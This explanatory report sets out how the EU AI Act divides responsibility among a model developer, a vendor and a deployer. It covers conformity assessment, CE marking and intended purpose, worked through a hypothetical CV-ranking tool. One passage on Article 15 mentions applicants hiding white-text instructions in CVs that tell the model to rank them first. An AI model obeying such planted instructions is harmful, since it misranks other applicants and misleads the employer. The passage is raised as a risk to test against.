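# Certifying an AI Model and Authorizing Its Use: How Responsibility Is Divided

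## Placing an AI system on the market and putting it to use

Product-safety law in the European Union separates whether a company may sell a product for a stated use from whether a particular organisation should use it at a given site, on given people, with given staff. The maker of an X-ray machine can show that the machine delivers the dose on the dial, but not that a clinic in Lyon has a shielded room and a trained radiographer, because nobody knows when the machine leaves the factory that this clinic will buy it. The manufacturer is therefore responsible for the sale, and the clinic, or an authority that supervises clinics, is responsible for the use.

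The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, extends this arrangement to AI. It uses much of the vocabulary of product safety, including the CE marking found on toys and kettles. The Act has no single name for the decision to use a system in a particular setting. This report uses the term "deployment authorization" for that decision, whether an organisation makes it for itself or a public authority makes it.

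In a hypothetical example, a developer, M, trains a large language model and sells access to it. A software vendor, V, builds a tool on that model that reads CVs and ranks the applicants for a vacancy. A retail chain, R, buys the tool and uses it to shortlist applicants for jobs in its shops.

### Models, systems and the firms behind them

M sells a model and V sells a system. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. A model is the trained component inside. According to a recital in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, a model becomes a system only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. M might supply its model as a download, as part of a software library, or through an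 application programming interface, which lets V's software send text to the model and receive text back.

M's model is also a *general-purpose AI model*, meaning it can do many distinct tasks competently and other firms can build it into many different systems. The definition does not refer to any particular use. If M also runs a public chatbot on the model, the chatbot is a *general-purpose AI system*, a finished product that can serve many purposes. V's tool contains the same model but serves only one purpose.

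The Act assigns duties by role. A *provider* develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has someone else develop it, and supplies it under its own name, whether for money or free of charge. M and V are both providers, M of a model and V of a system. V is also a *downstream provider*, a firm that integrates a model into a system. The legal definition also covers firms that integrate their own models, but the harder problems come up when, as here, the model is someone else's. A *deployer* uses an AI system under its own authority for purposes that aren't private. R is a deployer, but an applicant who asks M's chatbot to polish her CV is not, because her use is private.

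A firm can hold more than one role. If R's IT department wrote a ranking tool and R's recruiters used it, R would be both provider and deployer. R would also take over the provider's duties for V's tool if it resold the tool under R's name or made a *substantial modification* to it. A substantial modification is a change that V's original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose.

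Two more terms determine when a provider's duties fall due. *Placing on the market* means supplying a system or model in the EU for the first time in the course of business. *Putting into service* means supplying a system to a deployer for first use, or, for a firm that built a system for itself, using it for the first time. Without the second term, the rules would not cover the tool from R's IT department, because R never sells it. A model can be placed on the market but not put into service.

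Placing a system on the market and putting it into service are both steps the provider takes before ordinary use. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), released for comment in May, states that actual use does not affect a system's classification and that the provider must assess the intended use and meet the requirements before the system goes on sale or into service. V must therefore finish this work before it has met most of its customers.

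### What each firm knows and can change

M knows what data went into its model, how the training went and how the model scored on M's own tests. M can retrain the model, train it to refuse certain requests or retire a version. But M has probably never seen V's ranking instructions, let alone R's applicants, and if a thousand other firms build on the same model, M cannot practically study how each one uses it.

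V wrote the model's directions for comparing CVs, chose the scale for the scores, and picked the sample of CVs on which it measured errors. It can change all of these, or switch to a model from one of M's competitors. It usually cannot inspect M's training data, and it can alter the model itself only if M allows fine-tuning, which is further training on a customer's own examples. V also writes the *instructions for use*, the document in which a provider tells deployers what a system is for and how to use it properly. This may be the only detailed account of the tool that R ever receives.

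R knows the vacancy, the applicants and the staff who will read the ranking. It can have a recruiter read every CV in the bottom half, avoid using the tool for some kinds of job, or stop using it altogether. Much depends on these choices. A store manager with two hundred applications and one free afternoon will rely on a ranking far more than a recruiter who reads all two hundred, and V cannot learn from its tests on sample CVs which of the two will use the tool.

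Suppose the tool marks down people who took several years off to care for a relative. The cause may be M's training data, V's instructions to the model, or a cut-off score that R chose. None of the three firms has all the information it would need to identify the cause.

### What makes a system high-risk

Most AI systems never go through an assessment under the Act. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, sorts systems into four levels: a short list of banned practices, then high, limited, and minimal or no risk. The requirements that a provider must show it has met before sale apply to *high-risk AI systems*, and a system can qualify as high-risk in two ways.

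The Act classifies some AI systems as high-risk based on existing product law. Its Annex I lists EU laws on regulated products, such as medical devices and toys. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product, or if its provider intends it as a safety component of one, provided that an outside body must assess the product. The Commission's overview gives the example of AI in robot-assisted surgery.

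The other route is a list of uses in Annex III, and this is the one that matters to V. The list covers eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment and the management of workers
- essential private and public services
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- the administration of justice and democratic processes

A system used in one of these areas is high-risk only if its use matches an entry on the list, which is exhaustive until the Commission formally amends it. Recruitment is on the list, and the Commission's overview gives CV-sorting software as an example. *Employment Spotlight*, a summary of the draft guidelines by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, classifies tools that score, rank or shortlist candidates as high-risk, a category that includes V's tool.

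Whether a system falls under a listed use depends on its *intended purpose*, meaning the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation, including the context and conditions of use. It hardly depends on the technology. In one example from the European Commission's draft, a system that judges companies' creditworthiness from their balance sheets is not high-risk, but one that its provider intends for scoring individuals' credit is, even though the two could use much the same software.

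On the Commission's reading, having a human recruiter make the final choice does not by itself take V's tool out of the high-risk class, because human involvement cannot change a system's purpose. The Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so V can hardly offer it as a reason for leaving the class. If V split the tool into a module that extracts facts from CVs and another that ranks people, the draft would treat the two as one system whenever their joint output materially influences decisions about individuals. V could not then exclude the extraction module by claiming that it is harmless.

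The Act exempts systems that fall under a listed use but pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. The exemption excludes systems that profile people, and a tool that scores applicants from their personal data almost certainly profiles them. V's classification therefore looks secure. However, the guidelines are a draft and will not be binding even in final form, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

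V makes this classification itself. Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that police products on sale, can check it afterwards. A high-risk system can still be lawful, but meeting every requirement for its class does not make it lawful to use in every setting. R still has to comply with data protection and anti-discrimination law, whatever V has shown about the tool.

### "Certifying" usually means that the maker checks its own work

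A *conformity assessment* is the procedure that shows whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. When it is complete, the provider affixes the *CE marking* to declare that the system conforms to the applicable EU rules. People loosely call this certification, a word that suggests an independent examiner, but the law requires one only in some cases. In those cases, the assessment is carried out by a *notified body*, an independent organisation that a member state has designated for this work.

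Recital 43 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act this summer, explains that notified bodies currently have a role in only one of the eight Annex III areas, biometrics. V will therefore assess its own CV tool, sign its own declaration and affix the mark itself. This is ordinary practice in product law, and the mark still has some value because a false declaration exposes V to penalties. But R should read the mark as V's statement about its own product, not as evidence that an independent expert has tested the ranking.

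M's model gets no CE marking because the Act defines both conformity assessment and CE marking in terms of AI systems, and a model is not an AI system. M has duties under a separate chapter on general-purpose models, but none of them requires M to declare the model fit for a stated use. When V signs for the CV tool, it therefore vouches for a product whose most important component came from another firm without a CE marking or an assessment for use in recruitment.

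### When the rules apply

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its parts take effect in stages.

| Rules | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| Duties of providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |
| Commission enforcement of those duties | 2 August 2026 | unchanged |
| High-risk systems, listed uses (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

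M's duties are therefore already in force, except that providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents.

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules for both providers and deployers, so V and R have longer to wait. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules for listed uses would have started. The European Union's legislators said they delayed the rules mainly because the technical standards for meeting the requirements were late, as were the national authorities that are to supervise compliance.

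The standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), whose timeline the Parliament's research service updated this October, the Commission asked the European standards bodies for them in May 2023. Those bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management in organisations that provide AI systems, came out only in October 2026, and the others were still in development.

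The Commission had foreseen this difficulty. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), its original proposal tied the start of the high-risk rules to a decision by the Commission that standards and other compliance tools were available. The Council and the Parliament rejected that mechanism and set fixed dates instead. Firms can plan around a fixed date, but the new timetable does not guarantee that the remaining standards will be ready by December 2027.

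The rules are taking effect in a slightly odd order. Some already apply to a firm whose product has no stated use, but the high-risk rules will not apply for another year to a firm that sells a tool for ranking job applicants, or to a firm that uses one.

For V it could be longer still. The high-risk rules apply to a system that was on the market before the start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. (Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, but R is a private company.) Under the amending regulation, this applies to a type and model of system, not to each copy. If V lawfully sells one copy of its CV tool before 2 December 2027, it may keep selling identical copies afterwards without a conformity assessment or CE marking. But V would have to keep the design unchanged, which is hard to do for long when the product is built on a language model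 whose developer keeps replacing it.

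## What a conformity assessment covers

Before V signs the declaration for its CV tool, it must complete a procedure that EU law also applies to ordinary manufactured goods. The usual reference is the European Commission's *The ‘Blue Guide’ on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022), a manual for manufacturers, importers and authorities. The guide isn't legally binding but is key to interpreting the rules, according to *Updates to EU Blue Guide* (2022), a note from the British accountancy body ICAEW.

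### How a product gets its CE marking

A kettle is a simpler example of the steps an AI system goes through. Lawmakers first set *essential requirements*, which define the result a product must achieve or the hazard it must avoid. The law requires that a kettle not give its user an electric shock, but does not specify how thick the insulation must be. Until 1985, European lawmakers tried to put such details into legislation, product by product, and progress was very slow.

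The details now go into technical standards. A *harmonised standard* is one that a European standards body has written at the Commission's request. A maker that follows it gets a *presumption of conformity*: authorities treat the product as meeting the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. Following the standard is voluntary, so a firm that invents a new kind of insulation can test it in its own way, but it then has to convince the authorities that its tests prove as much as the standard's tests would.

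The maker also has to assess the risks by listing the hazards that could arise in intended use and foreseeable misuse and deciding how the design will deal with each. It must do this even if it follows a standard, because the standard may not cover every hazard of the product. For instance, if a phone app can switch the kettle on, someone could start it from another town while it is empty.

The results go into the *technical documentation*, a file that describes the design, the risk assessment, the standards applied and the test results. The maker generally keeps this file for ten years and shows it to the authorities on request. Customers have no general right to see it.

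EU law sets out standard procedures for conformity assessment, called modules, and the law on each type of product specifies which modules its maker may use. In the simplest module, the maker does all the checking. In others, a notified body examines a specimen of the product or audits the maker's quality control system. Lawmakers generally require more outside involvement for more dangerous products, and none for some products, such as kettles.

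The maker then signs an *EU declaration of conformity* and affixes the CE marking. By signing, it takes responsibility for the product, even if a notified body was involved. If a notified body helped check production, its identification number appears next to the marking. The AI Act has a similar rule, so R could see from the missing number that V had assessed its own tool.

Public authorities usually become involved only once the product is on sale. They can take samples, demand the technical documentation, and order the maker to correct the product, withdraw it from sale or recall it from customers.

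### Most of the AI standards do not exist yet

Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act correspond to the kettle's essential requirements. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations that work together on AI, are responsible for the matching standards and have finished one, EN 18286.

According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October. There is a delay because a standard gives no presumption of conformity until the European Commission has checked it against the Act and listed it in the EU's Official Journal, as the Commission's *General FAQ* explains.

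EN 18286 covers the provider's quality management system, meaning the procedures by which a firm controls design, testing, changes and complaints. Article 17 of the Act requires such a system separately from the requirements for the product, so V could follow every procedure in the standard and still sell a tool that ranks people badly. The standard therefore changes rather little for V, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced that it "changes everything".

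The standards for the tool itself are less far along. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) reports that the drafts on risk management, cybersecurity and logging were out for public consultation in July, and that those on bias and data quality were due to follow in September. A list from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité shows the standards on transparency and human oversight as still under development.

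CEN and CENELEC have shortened their procedure to catch up. A draft normally goes through an "Enquiry", in which national members and other interested parties comment, and then a formal vote. Under CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft that does well in the Enquiry can skip the vote, and the committee deals with the comments in the next version. The two bodies called this exceptional and temporary. EN 18286 went to a formal vote anyway, according to Danish Standards, but later standards that skip the vote could be published with faults that reviewers have already pointed out.

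There is also some concern about who can follow the drafting of the standards. In November, Teresa Anjinho, the EU's Ombudswoman, called for more openness, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The concern seems reasonable, since a committee that chooses how to measure bias helps decide what the law will mean in practice.

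Even a complete set of standards would leave the hardest decisions to V, such as how many suitable applicants its tool may wrongly rank near the bottom. The draft standard on risk management requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels, according to *AI Risk Management*, the project page of the German standards institute DIN.

M has even fewer standards to work from. The European Parliament's research service reports that, as of October, the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models. The Commission directs developers to a code of practice instead, but following the code gives them no presumption of conformity.

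### Who carries out the assessment

Article 43 of the Act sets out three routes, and V's is the simplest. According to *Article 43*, a page in the European Commission's online guide to the Act, for listed uses outside biometrics the provider must use *internal control*, a procedure with no notified body. V could pay a consultant to examine the tool, but the consultant's report would have no special status under the Act. The Commission can later bring in notified bodies for these uses, but it must first consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether there are enough notified bodies to do the work.

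Providers of high-risk biometric systems, such as those that identify people at a distance or infer their emotions, may assess the system themselves or use a notified body if they have fully applied harmonised standards covering the requirements. They have the same choice if they rely on *common specifications*, which the Commission can write as a substitute for standards. Otherwise, they must use a notified body. For systems meant for the police or for immigration and asylum authorities, a market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place.

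EN 18286 covers none of Articles 9 to 15, so if the high-risk rules applied today and the European Commission had issued no common specifications, all of these biometric systems would need an outside assessment by a notified body. As more standards appear, more providers will be able to avoid this assessment. The Commission's request to the standards bodies indicates that a provider that follows only part of a standard can get a presumption of conformity for that part. However, the provider would still need the outside assessment.

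This summer's EU amendments added a special arrangement for firms that develop both a system and the general-purpose model inside it. If M built an emotion-recognition system on its own model and the system needed an outside assessment, the Commission's AI Office would be responsible for it. The Commission would have a notified body do the assessment on its behalf, and M would pay.

The third route is for AI in regulated products, where the provider follows the procedure in the product's own law. The European Commission's draft guidelines give the example of AI that optimises combustion in a household gas appliance. The AI is meant to save energy, but it counts as a safety component if its failure could cause an explosion or a build-up of carbon monoxide. The manufacturer already needs a notified body to examine the appliance under the rules on gas appliances, and that examination would also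 have to cover Articles 9 to 15.

The European Union's amendments changed this route in several ways:

- The assessment must now include the provider's quality management system as well as the product.
- Notified bodies that already work under a product law can assess the AI too, if authorities have checked their competence and independence. They must apply for a separate designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the rules for AI in products start.
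- If a product law lets manufacturers who follow harmonised standards assess their own products, adding high-risk AI does not remove that option. But the manufacturer must then also apply standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements.
- If a system is both a regulated product and a listed use, the product's procedure applies. Software that ranks emergency patients by urgency is a listed use and may also be a medical device, in which case its provider follows the medical device procedure.

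### Machinery now has its own rules

The amendments also took machinery out of the third route by moving it from Section A of Annex I to Section B. For products in Section A, such as toys, lifts and medical devices, the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply directly, alongside the product's own law. For products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, very little of the Act applies, and the EU instead writes matching requirements into the law for that sector.

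A robot arm might have an AI component that stops it when a person comes close. Under the original AI Act, its manufacturer would have had to satisfy both that Act and the Machinery Regulation. Lawmakers thought the two might overlap, and the Act was changed. In practice, the change excludes the AI Act's technical obligations, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, an account by EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks.

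Similar obligations are supposed to return through the Machinery Regulation. The European Union's amending regulation requires the Commission to add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI, which must apply by 2 August 2028. These requirements must reflect Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can use the AI Act's standards to show that they comply.

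The manufacturer will therefore face much the same product requirements, but under one law. The change is greater for the factory that uses the robot, because Article 26 of the AI Act, which sets out deployers' duties, no longer applies to machinery and is not among the provisions that the Commission must carry over. The factory still has duties under workplace safety law, but that law was not written with AI in mind.

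### What V has to show

V makes three checks under internal control, which Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces from the Act. V verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17, examines its technical documentation to see whether the tool meets the requirements, and verifies that its design process and its plan for monitoring the tool after sale match that documentation.

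The requirements themselves are in Articles 9 to 15, which Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) prints with this summer's changes marked. For the CV tool they come to roughly this:

| Article | What V must show |
|---|---|
| 9: risk management | V has identified how the tool could harm applicants, in proper use and in foreseeable misuse, has reduced those risks, and can justify accepting what remains |
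| 10: data | The data sets are relevant and sufficiently representative for the tool's purpose, and V has looked for biases and addressed them |
| 11: technical documentation | The file describes the tool, how V developed and tested it, and how V used M's model |
| 12: record-keeping | The tool automatically logs events, so that someone can later trace a problem |
| 13: transparency | R can interpret the scores, and the instructions for use state the tool's purpose, accuracy and known limits |
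| 14: human oversight | A recruiter can understand what the tool does badly, disregard a ranking and stop the tool |
| 15: accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | The tool performs at an appropriate level and withstands errors and attacks |

None of these articles sets a minimum score that a system must reach. Suppose V asks experienced recruiters to judge 1,000 sample CVs, and the tool puts 6% of all suitable applicants in the bottom half, but 15% of suitable applicants who took a career break. Article 9 requires V to test against measures and thresholds set in advance, but V chose the thresholds itself. V might rewrite its directions to the model and test again, or decide that the remaining gap is acceptable and describe it in the instructions for use. A market surveillance authority could later disagree, as could a court applying anti-discrimination law, particularly if most of the people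 with career breaks are women.

Article 10 is awkward because V controls its sample of CVs but not M's training data. V can test the finished tool for bias, but a test for ethnic bias may need information about applicants' ethnicity, which data protection law restricts. The European Union's amended text lets V use such information if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough. V must keep the information secure, not pass it on, and delete it after correcting the bias.

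Under Article 15, V has to consider applicants who try to cheat. For example, an applicant might add white text to a CV, invisible to a recruiter, with an instruction for the model to rank them first. V can test for this trick and filter out some versions, but it would be hard to show that no version will ever work.

V can satisfy Article 14 only in part, because R's staff carry out the oversight. V can show that the tool has a working override button and that the screen warns users against relying too much on the scores, but not that a store manager with two hundred applications will heed the warning.

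If V concludes that the tool complies, V signs the declaration, adds a digital CE marking and registers the tool in an EU database. R receives the instructions for use but has no general right to the full technical documentation, which contains most of the evidence.

### What an outside assessor can miss

R might reasonably prefer a tool that someone other than V has checked. The best-known evidence on how useful such a check is comes from the case of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer of silicone breast implants.

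PIP's implants carried the CE marking. The medical device law of the time required a notified body for this, and PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company. TÜV Rheinland examined the design documents, which described implants filled with an approved medical silicone, and visited the factory to audit PIP's quality system. But PIP was filling many of its implants with a cheaper industrial silicone, and its staff hid the evidence before the auditors arrived. By the time French authorities discovered the fraud in 2010, hundreds of thousands of women around the world had PIP implants.

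Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed in 2012, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that TÜV Rheinland would have discovered that PIP was not using the approved silicone if it had checked PIP's invoices and delivery notes. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's Court of Justice what a notified body had to do.

In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (case C-219/15, February 2017), the EU court held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices themselves or check the manufacturer's business records. But if there was evidence that a device might not comply, the notified body had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court also held that notified bodies were involved to protect patients, but that national law determined whether patients could claim damages from a notified body at fault.

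National courts then reached different conclusions. The German court dismissed Schmitt's claim in June 2017. In a 2020 ruling on a health insurer's claim for the cost of its members' operations, it held that a notified body could in principle be liable to patients and sent the case back to a lower court. In France, the Court of Cassation in 2018 overturned a judgment that had cleared TÜV Rheinland, and the Paris court of appeal found the company negligent in 2021.

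PIP is an extreme case because the manufacturer set out to deceive its auditors, and EU law has since made unannounced audits of medical device manufacturers compulsory. The AI Act also lets notified bodies do more than review paperwork. They can examine the training and testing data, run their own tests and, as a last resort, get access to the trained model. These powers would probably catch many honest mistakes, but they would be less effective against a provider that submitted one version of its software for assessment and ran another for its customers. That swap would be easier to hide than PIP's silicone, because a provider that runs its system on its own servers has no physical material to conceal.

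### The limits of a sound assessment

Even without fraud, customers can end up with a different product from the one in the file. V's documentation describes the tool with a particular version of M's model. If M replaces that version, R's recruiters may be using a tool whose error rates nobody has measured, though its name, screens and CE marking are the same. V must then repeat the assessment only if the change counts as a substantial modification.

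V's evidence is also specific to the intended purpose. If V designed and tested the tool for shop jobs, a low error rate there is weak evidence of how well it would rank applicants for the chain's legal department.

Evidence can also go out of date even if the tool and its purpose stay the same. Suppose V collected its sample CVs before most applicants began writing CVs with chatbots. The tool may have learned to reward fluent, well-organised writing, which no longer distinguishes many applicants. The Act requires V to keep monitoring the tool after sale, but V will find it hard to detect such a change unless R reports how well its hires performed.

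Under Article 82 of the Act, a market surveillance authority may find that a high-risk system complies with the Act but still endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The authority must then require the firm responsible to remove the danger, and the firm cannot refuse on the ground that its conformity assessment was correct.

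## Intended purpose as the limit of an assessment

V decides what the CV tool is intended for, and V's declaration covers only that use. The AI Act's term for this use is "intended purpose", defined in Article 3(12).

The definition includes context and conditions, so "ranking job applicants" is only part of an intended purpose. V might specify shop jobs in Belgium, CVs in French or Dutch, and a recruiter who reads each CV before rejecting anyone, and each of these details narrows what V has to test.

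The definition covers sales materials as well as technical documents because a firm's engineers and sales staff may describe the product differently. If V advertises the tool on its website for "every vacancy in your company", it will struggle to argue that the purpose is limited to shop jobs, even if that limit appears in its technical documentation.

### Purpose, capability, use and misuse

A system's intended purpose is easy to confuse with what the system can do, what people actually do with it, and what the provider should expect them to do wrong.

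| | Example for V's tool | Consequence for V |
|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Ranking applicants for shop jobs | Determines whether the tool is high-risk and what V must test |
| Reasonably foreseeable misuse | A store manager rejects the bottom half unread, against the instructions | V must assess the risk and warn R about it |
| Capability | The tool could also rank prospective tenants for a landlord | None by itself |
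| Actual use | R ranks applicants for its legal department | No effect on the classification, though V may learn of it through monitoring |

In its draft guidelines, the European Commission gives the example of software that compares suppliers' bids. Such software does not become a recruitment system just because it could evaluate a bid from a self-employed person. The Commission adds that the software must not in practice select the person instead of the bid. This condition is hard to reconcile with its general position that actual use doesn't affect classification.

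Article 3(13) defines *reasonably foreseeable misuse* as use that departs from the intended purpose but may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. V must evaluate the risks of such misuse under Article 9, and its instructions must describe the circumstances in which those risks could arise. But V doesn't have to show that the tool performs well when misused. For example, if V expects some customers to try the tool on lawyers, it must consider what could go wrong, but it doesn't have to measure how well the tool ranks them.

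These duties apply only to high-risk systems, so foreseeable misuse adds to V's work on a tool that is already high-risk, but it cannot make a system high-risk. This limit matters little for V but a great deal for the provider of a general-purpose chatbot.

### How purpose divides the work

The provider is responsible for how the system performs in its stated use, and the deployer is responsible for staying within that use. Suppose V states in its instructions that the tool puts 6% of suitable applicants for shop jobs in the bottom half. If R uses the tool for shop jobs and the true figure is 20%, V has to explain its tests. If R uses it for accounting jobs and the figure is 20%, R has to explain that choice, because V made no claim about accountants. Article 26 requires R to follow the instructions for use, so V's stated purpose also limits what R may do with the tool.

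How well this division works depends on the wording. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a retailer much like R. The paper was written for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft. In the example, the vendor has assessed its tool for entry-level shop jobs, and the retailer starts using it for all its vacancies without adding any data or features. Schnurr considers it unclear whether this expansion is large enough to count as a change of purpose, because both uses fall under the same entry on the Act's list. The case would be easier if the retailer used the tool to decide which employees to promote, because that is a separate entry.

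V could avoid the uncertainty by stating a broader purpose, such as "ranking applicants for any job in a retail company". R could then use the tool to rank applicants for its legal department within the stated purpose, but V would need evidence that the tool works for lawyers as well as for cashiers.

Use outside the stated purpose is sometimes lawful. Doctors use medical devices this way, which is known as off-label use. A customer that changes an AI system's purpose may have to take on the provider's duties.

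### Two rulings on medical devices

The idea that the maker's purpose decides which rules apply is older than the AI Act. The EU's Court of Justice developed it in two cases about medical devices.

The first case, *Brain Products v BioSemi* (C-219/11, November 2012), concerned ActiveTwo, a system that records human brain activity. BioSemi, a Dutch company, sold it without the CE marking for medical devices. Brain Products, a German competitor, asked the German courts to stop the sales. BioSemi replied that it did not intend ActiveTwo for medical use, and that the possibility of turning it into a diagnostic device made no difference.

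Brain Products had a reasonable argument. The directive then in force listed several kinds of medical device, including products for investigating a "physiological process", with no mention of medicine in that entry. Brain activity is plainly a physiological process. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU court whether such a product also needed a medical purpose to count as a medical device.

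The EU court held that a product that measures how the body works is a medical device only if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose. It pointed out that some sports equipment measures how the body's organs work but has no medical use, and that a manufacturer who does not intend a product for medical purposes cannot be required to certify it as a medical device. The court also drew on a 2007 amendment, which required the manufacturer to intend software for a specifically medical purpose, even if the software was used in a medical setting.

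Five years later, the court applied this test to software in *Snitem and Philips France* (case C-329/16, December 2017). French law required a national certificate for software that helps doctors write prescriptions. Philips sold such a program for intensive care and anaesthesia, and it had a CE marking as a medical device. Philips and Snitem, the French trade association for medical technology, argued that France could not demand a second certificate for a product that already had the marking.

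The court held that software is a medical device if it uses a particular patient's data to detect contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses, even if it never acts on the patient's body. Software that only stores or transmits patients' records is not a medical device, even if the same doctor uses it in the same ward. If a program does both, only the modules with a medical purpose need the CE marking, and a member state cannot require a further certificate for those modules.

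Brain Products gives makers a good deal of freedom, but Snitem suggests a limit. The court inferred the purpose of Philips's software largely from its functions, so a company probably could not avoid the rules by selling a dose checker as an archive. This reasoning works well for products that do one thing but is less helpful for a chatbot that can check doses, rank applicants and write speeches.

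### When a provider names no particular purpose

Paragraph 12 of the European Commission's draft guidelines addresses such products. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, after missing a February deadline (Duball, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*). The consultation was due to close on 23 June (Slaughter and May, *Guidelines on how to comply with high risk AI finally published*), but the Commission later extended it to 23 July.

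The wording of paragraph 12 could still change, because there seems to be no final version of the guidelines yet. In September, the European Commission's page *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* still described them as a draft awaiting formal adoption. Slaughter and May, a British law firm, found no formal timetable, only a plan to finish before the high-risk rules apply. *Draft high-risk guidelines*, from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, gives the end of 2026 as the target.

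Under that paragraph, the European Commission looks at how the provider presents the system across all its materials. If the provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat its purpose as including those uses, which makes the system high-risk. This applies in particular to uses that are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do.

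A disclaimer isn't enough if the provider's examples or product positioning promote the use it excludes. Limits must be clear, concrete and consistent across all the materials.

A model's capability therefore matters when the provider has left its purpose open. Leaving the purpose open also changes how a foreseeable use is classified. A recruiter who pastes CVs into a chatbot is misusing it, however foreseeably, if the provider has consistently excluded hiring, but the same act may be part of the intended purpose if the provider has excluded nothing.

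The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads the paragraph as a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes. It warns that this may set a demanding standard for providers, many of which, it notes, advertise uses in human resources and recruitment.

A provider could challenge the presumption in court. Article 3(12) refers to the use that the provider has specified, and a company that advertises a chatbot "for any task" has arguably not specified hiring. The Commission also counts contracts, terms of service and usage policies, which the Act's definition does not mention. But if the court accepted the provider's argument, companies could reduce their duties by advertising their products more vaguely, and legislators are unlikely to have wanted that. The Commission's reading seems better, though it is far from certain.

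### Three ways to sell a chatbot

Suppose M sells businesses a chatbot built on its own model.

**M sells the chatbot for everything.** M promises help with "any task at work" on its website, and its documents exclude no uses. On the Commission's reading, the chatbot is high-risk because ranking job applicants is an obvious task at work and the chatbot can do it. Scoring people's credit, marking exams and assessing claims for public benefits are also obvious tasks at work. M would need suitable test data, error rates and instructions for each of these uses before it could sign a declaration of conformity.

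M would almost certainly exclude the high-risk uses instead. Paragraph 12 may therefore lead to many more exclusions than tests. R would still benefit somewhat from learning that M does not vouch for its chatbot in hiring.

**M excludes hiring but advertises it.** M's terms of service prohibit customers from using the chatbot to select staff, but a video on its website shows a recruiter pasting in forty CVs and asking for the best five. The Commission describes this contradiction, and the disclaimer fails. M must either remove the video and any other material that promotes this use, or assess the chatbot for recruitment.

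It would be harder to judge a video that showed a less important task. The European Commission's examples for recruitment draw some fairly fine distinctions:

- Software that only schedules interviews is exempt, because it performs a narrow procedural task.
- Software that writes a job description from requirements set by a human recruiter is also exempt. If it chooses the required qualifications itself, it is high-risk.
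- Software that helps applicants adapt their own CVs to a vacancy is outside the listed use, because the employer doesn't control it.
- Software that scores applicants' answers to decide who gets an interview is high-risk.

The Commission wrote these examples for separate products, but one chatbot can do all four tasks. M could probably advertise interview scheduling safely if it consistently excluded evaluating candidates. A general slogan such as "your partner in recruitment" would be riskier, because customers could not tell from it which tasks M intends.

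Suppose M's terms, sales materials and technical documentation all exclude using its chatbot to evaluate job applicants, but a survey finds that a fifth of its business customers use it for this. On the Commission's reading, the chatbot is still not high-risk, because its intended purpose does not include a listed use. M therefore has none of the duties that apply to high-risk systems, including the duty to assess the risks of foreseeable misuse, even though the survey has documented this misuse.

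An authority could still examine whether the exclusion is genuine. If M's sales staff help customers set up CV rankings, their statements contradict the terms of service, and M is in the same position as the firm with the video. If M merely knows about the practice and keeps collecting subscriptions, the authority's case is much weaker. The draft does not address whether widespread use that the provider knows about can outweigh a consistent exclusion.

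The Commission asks for more for elections. Systems intended to influence how people vote are on the high-risk list, but the Commission says this entry does not cover a general-purpose chatbot if it has sufficient safeguards, such as replying that it cannot give voting advice. *Intentionality Unlocked*, European Partnership for Democracy's analysis of the election rules, also lists such chatbots as excluded.

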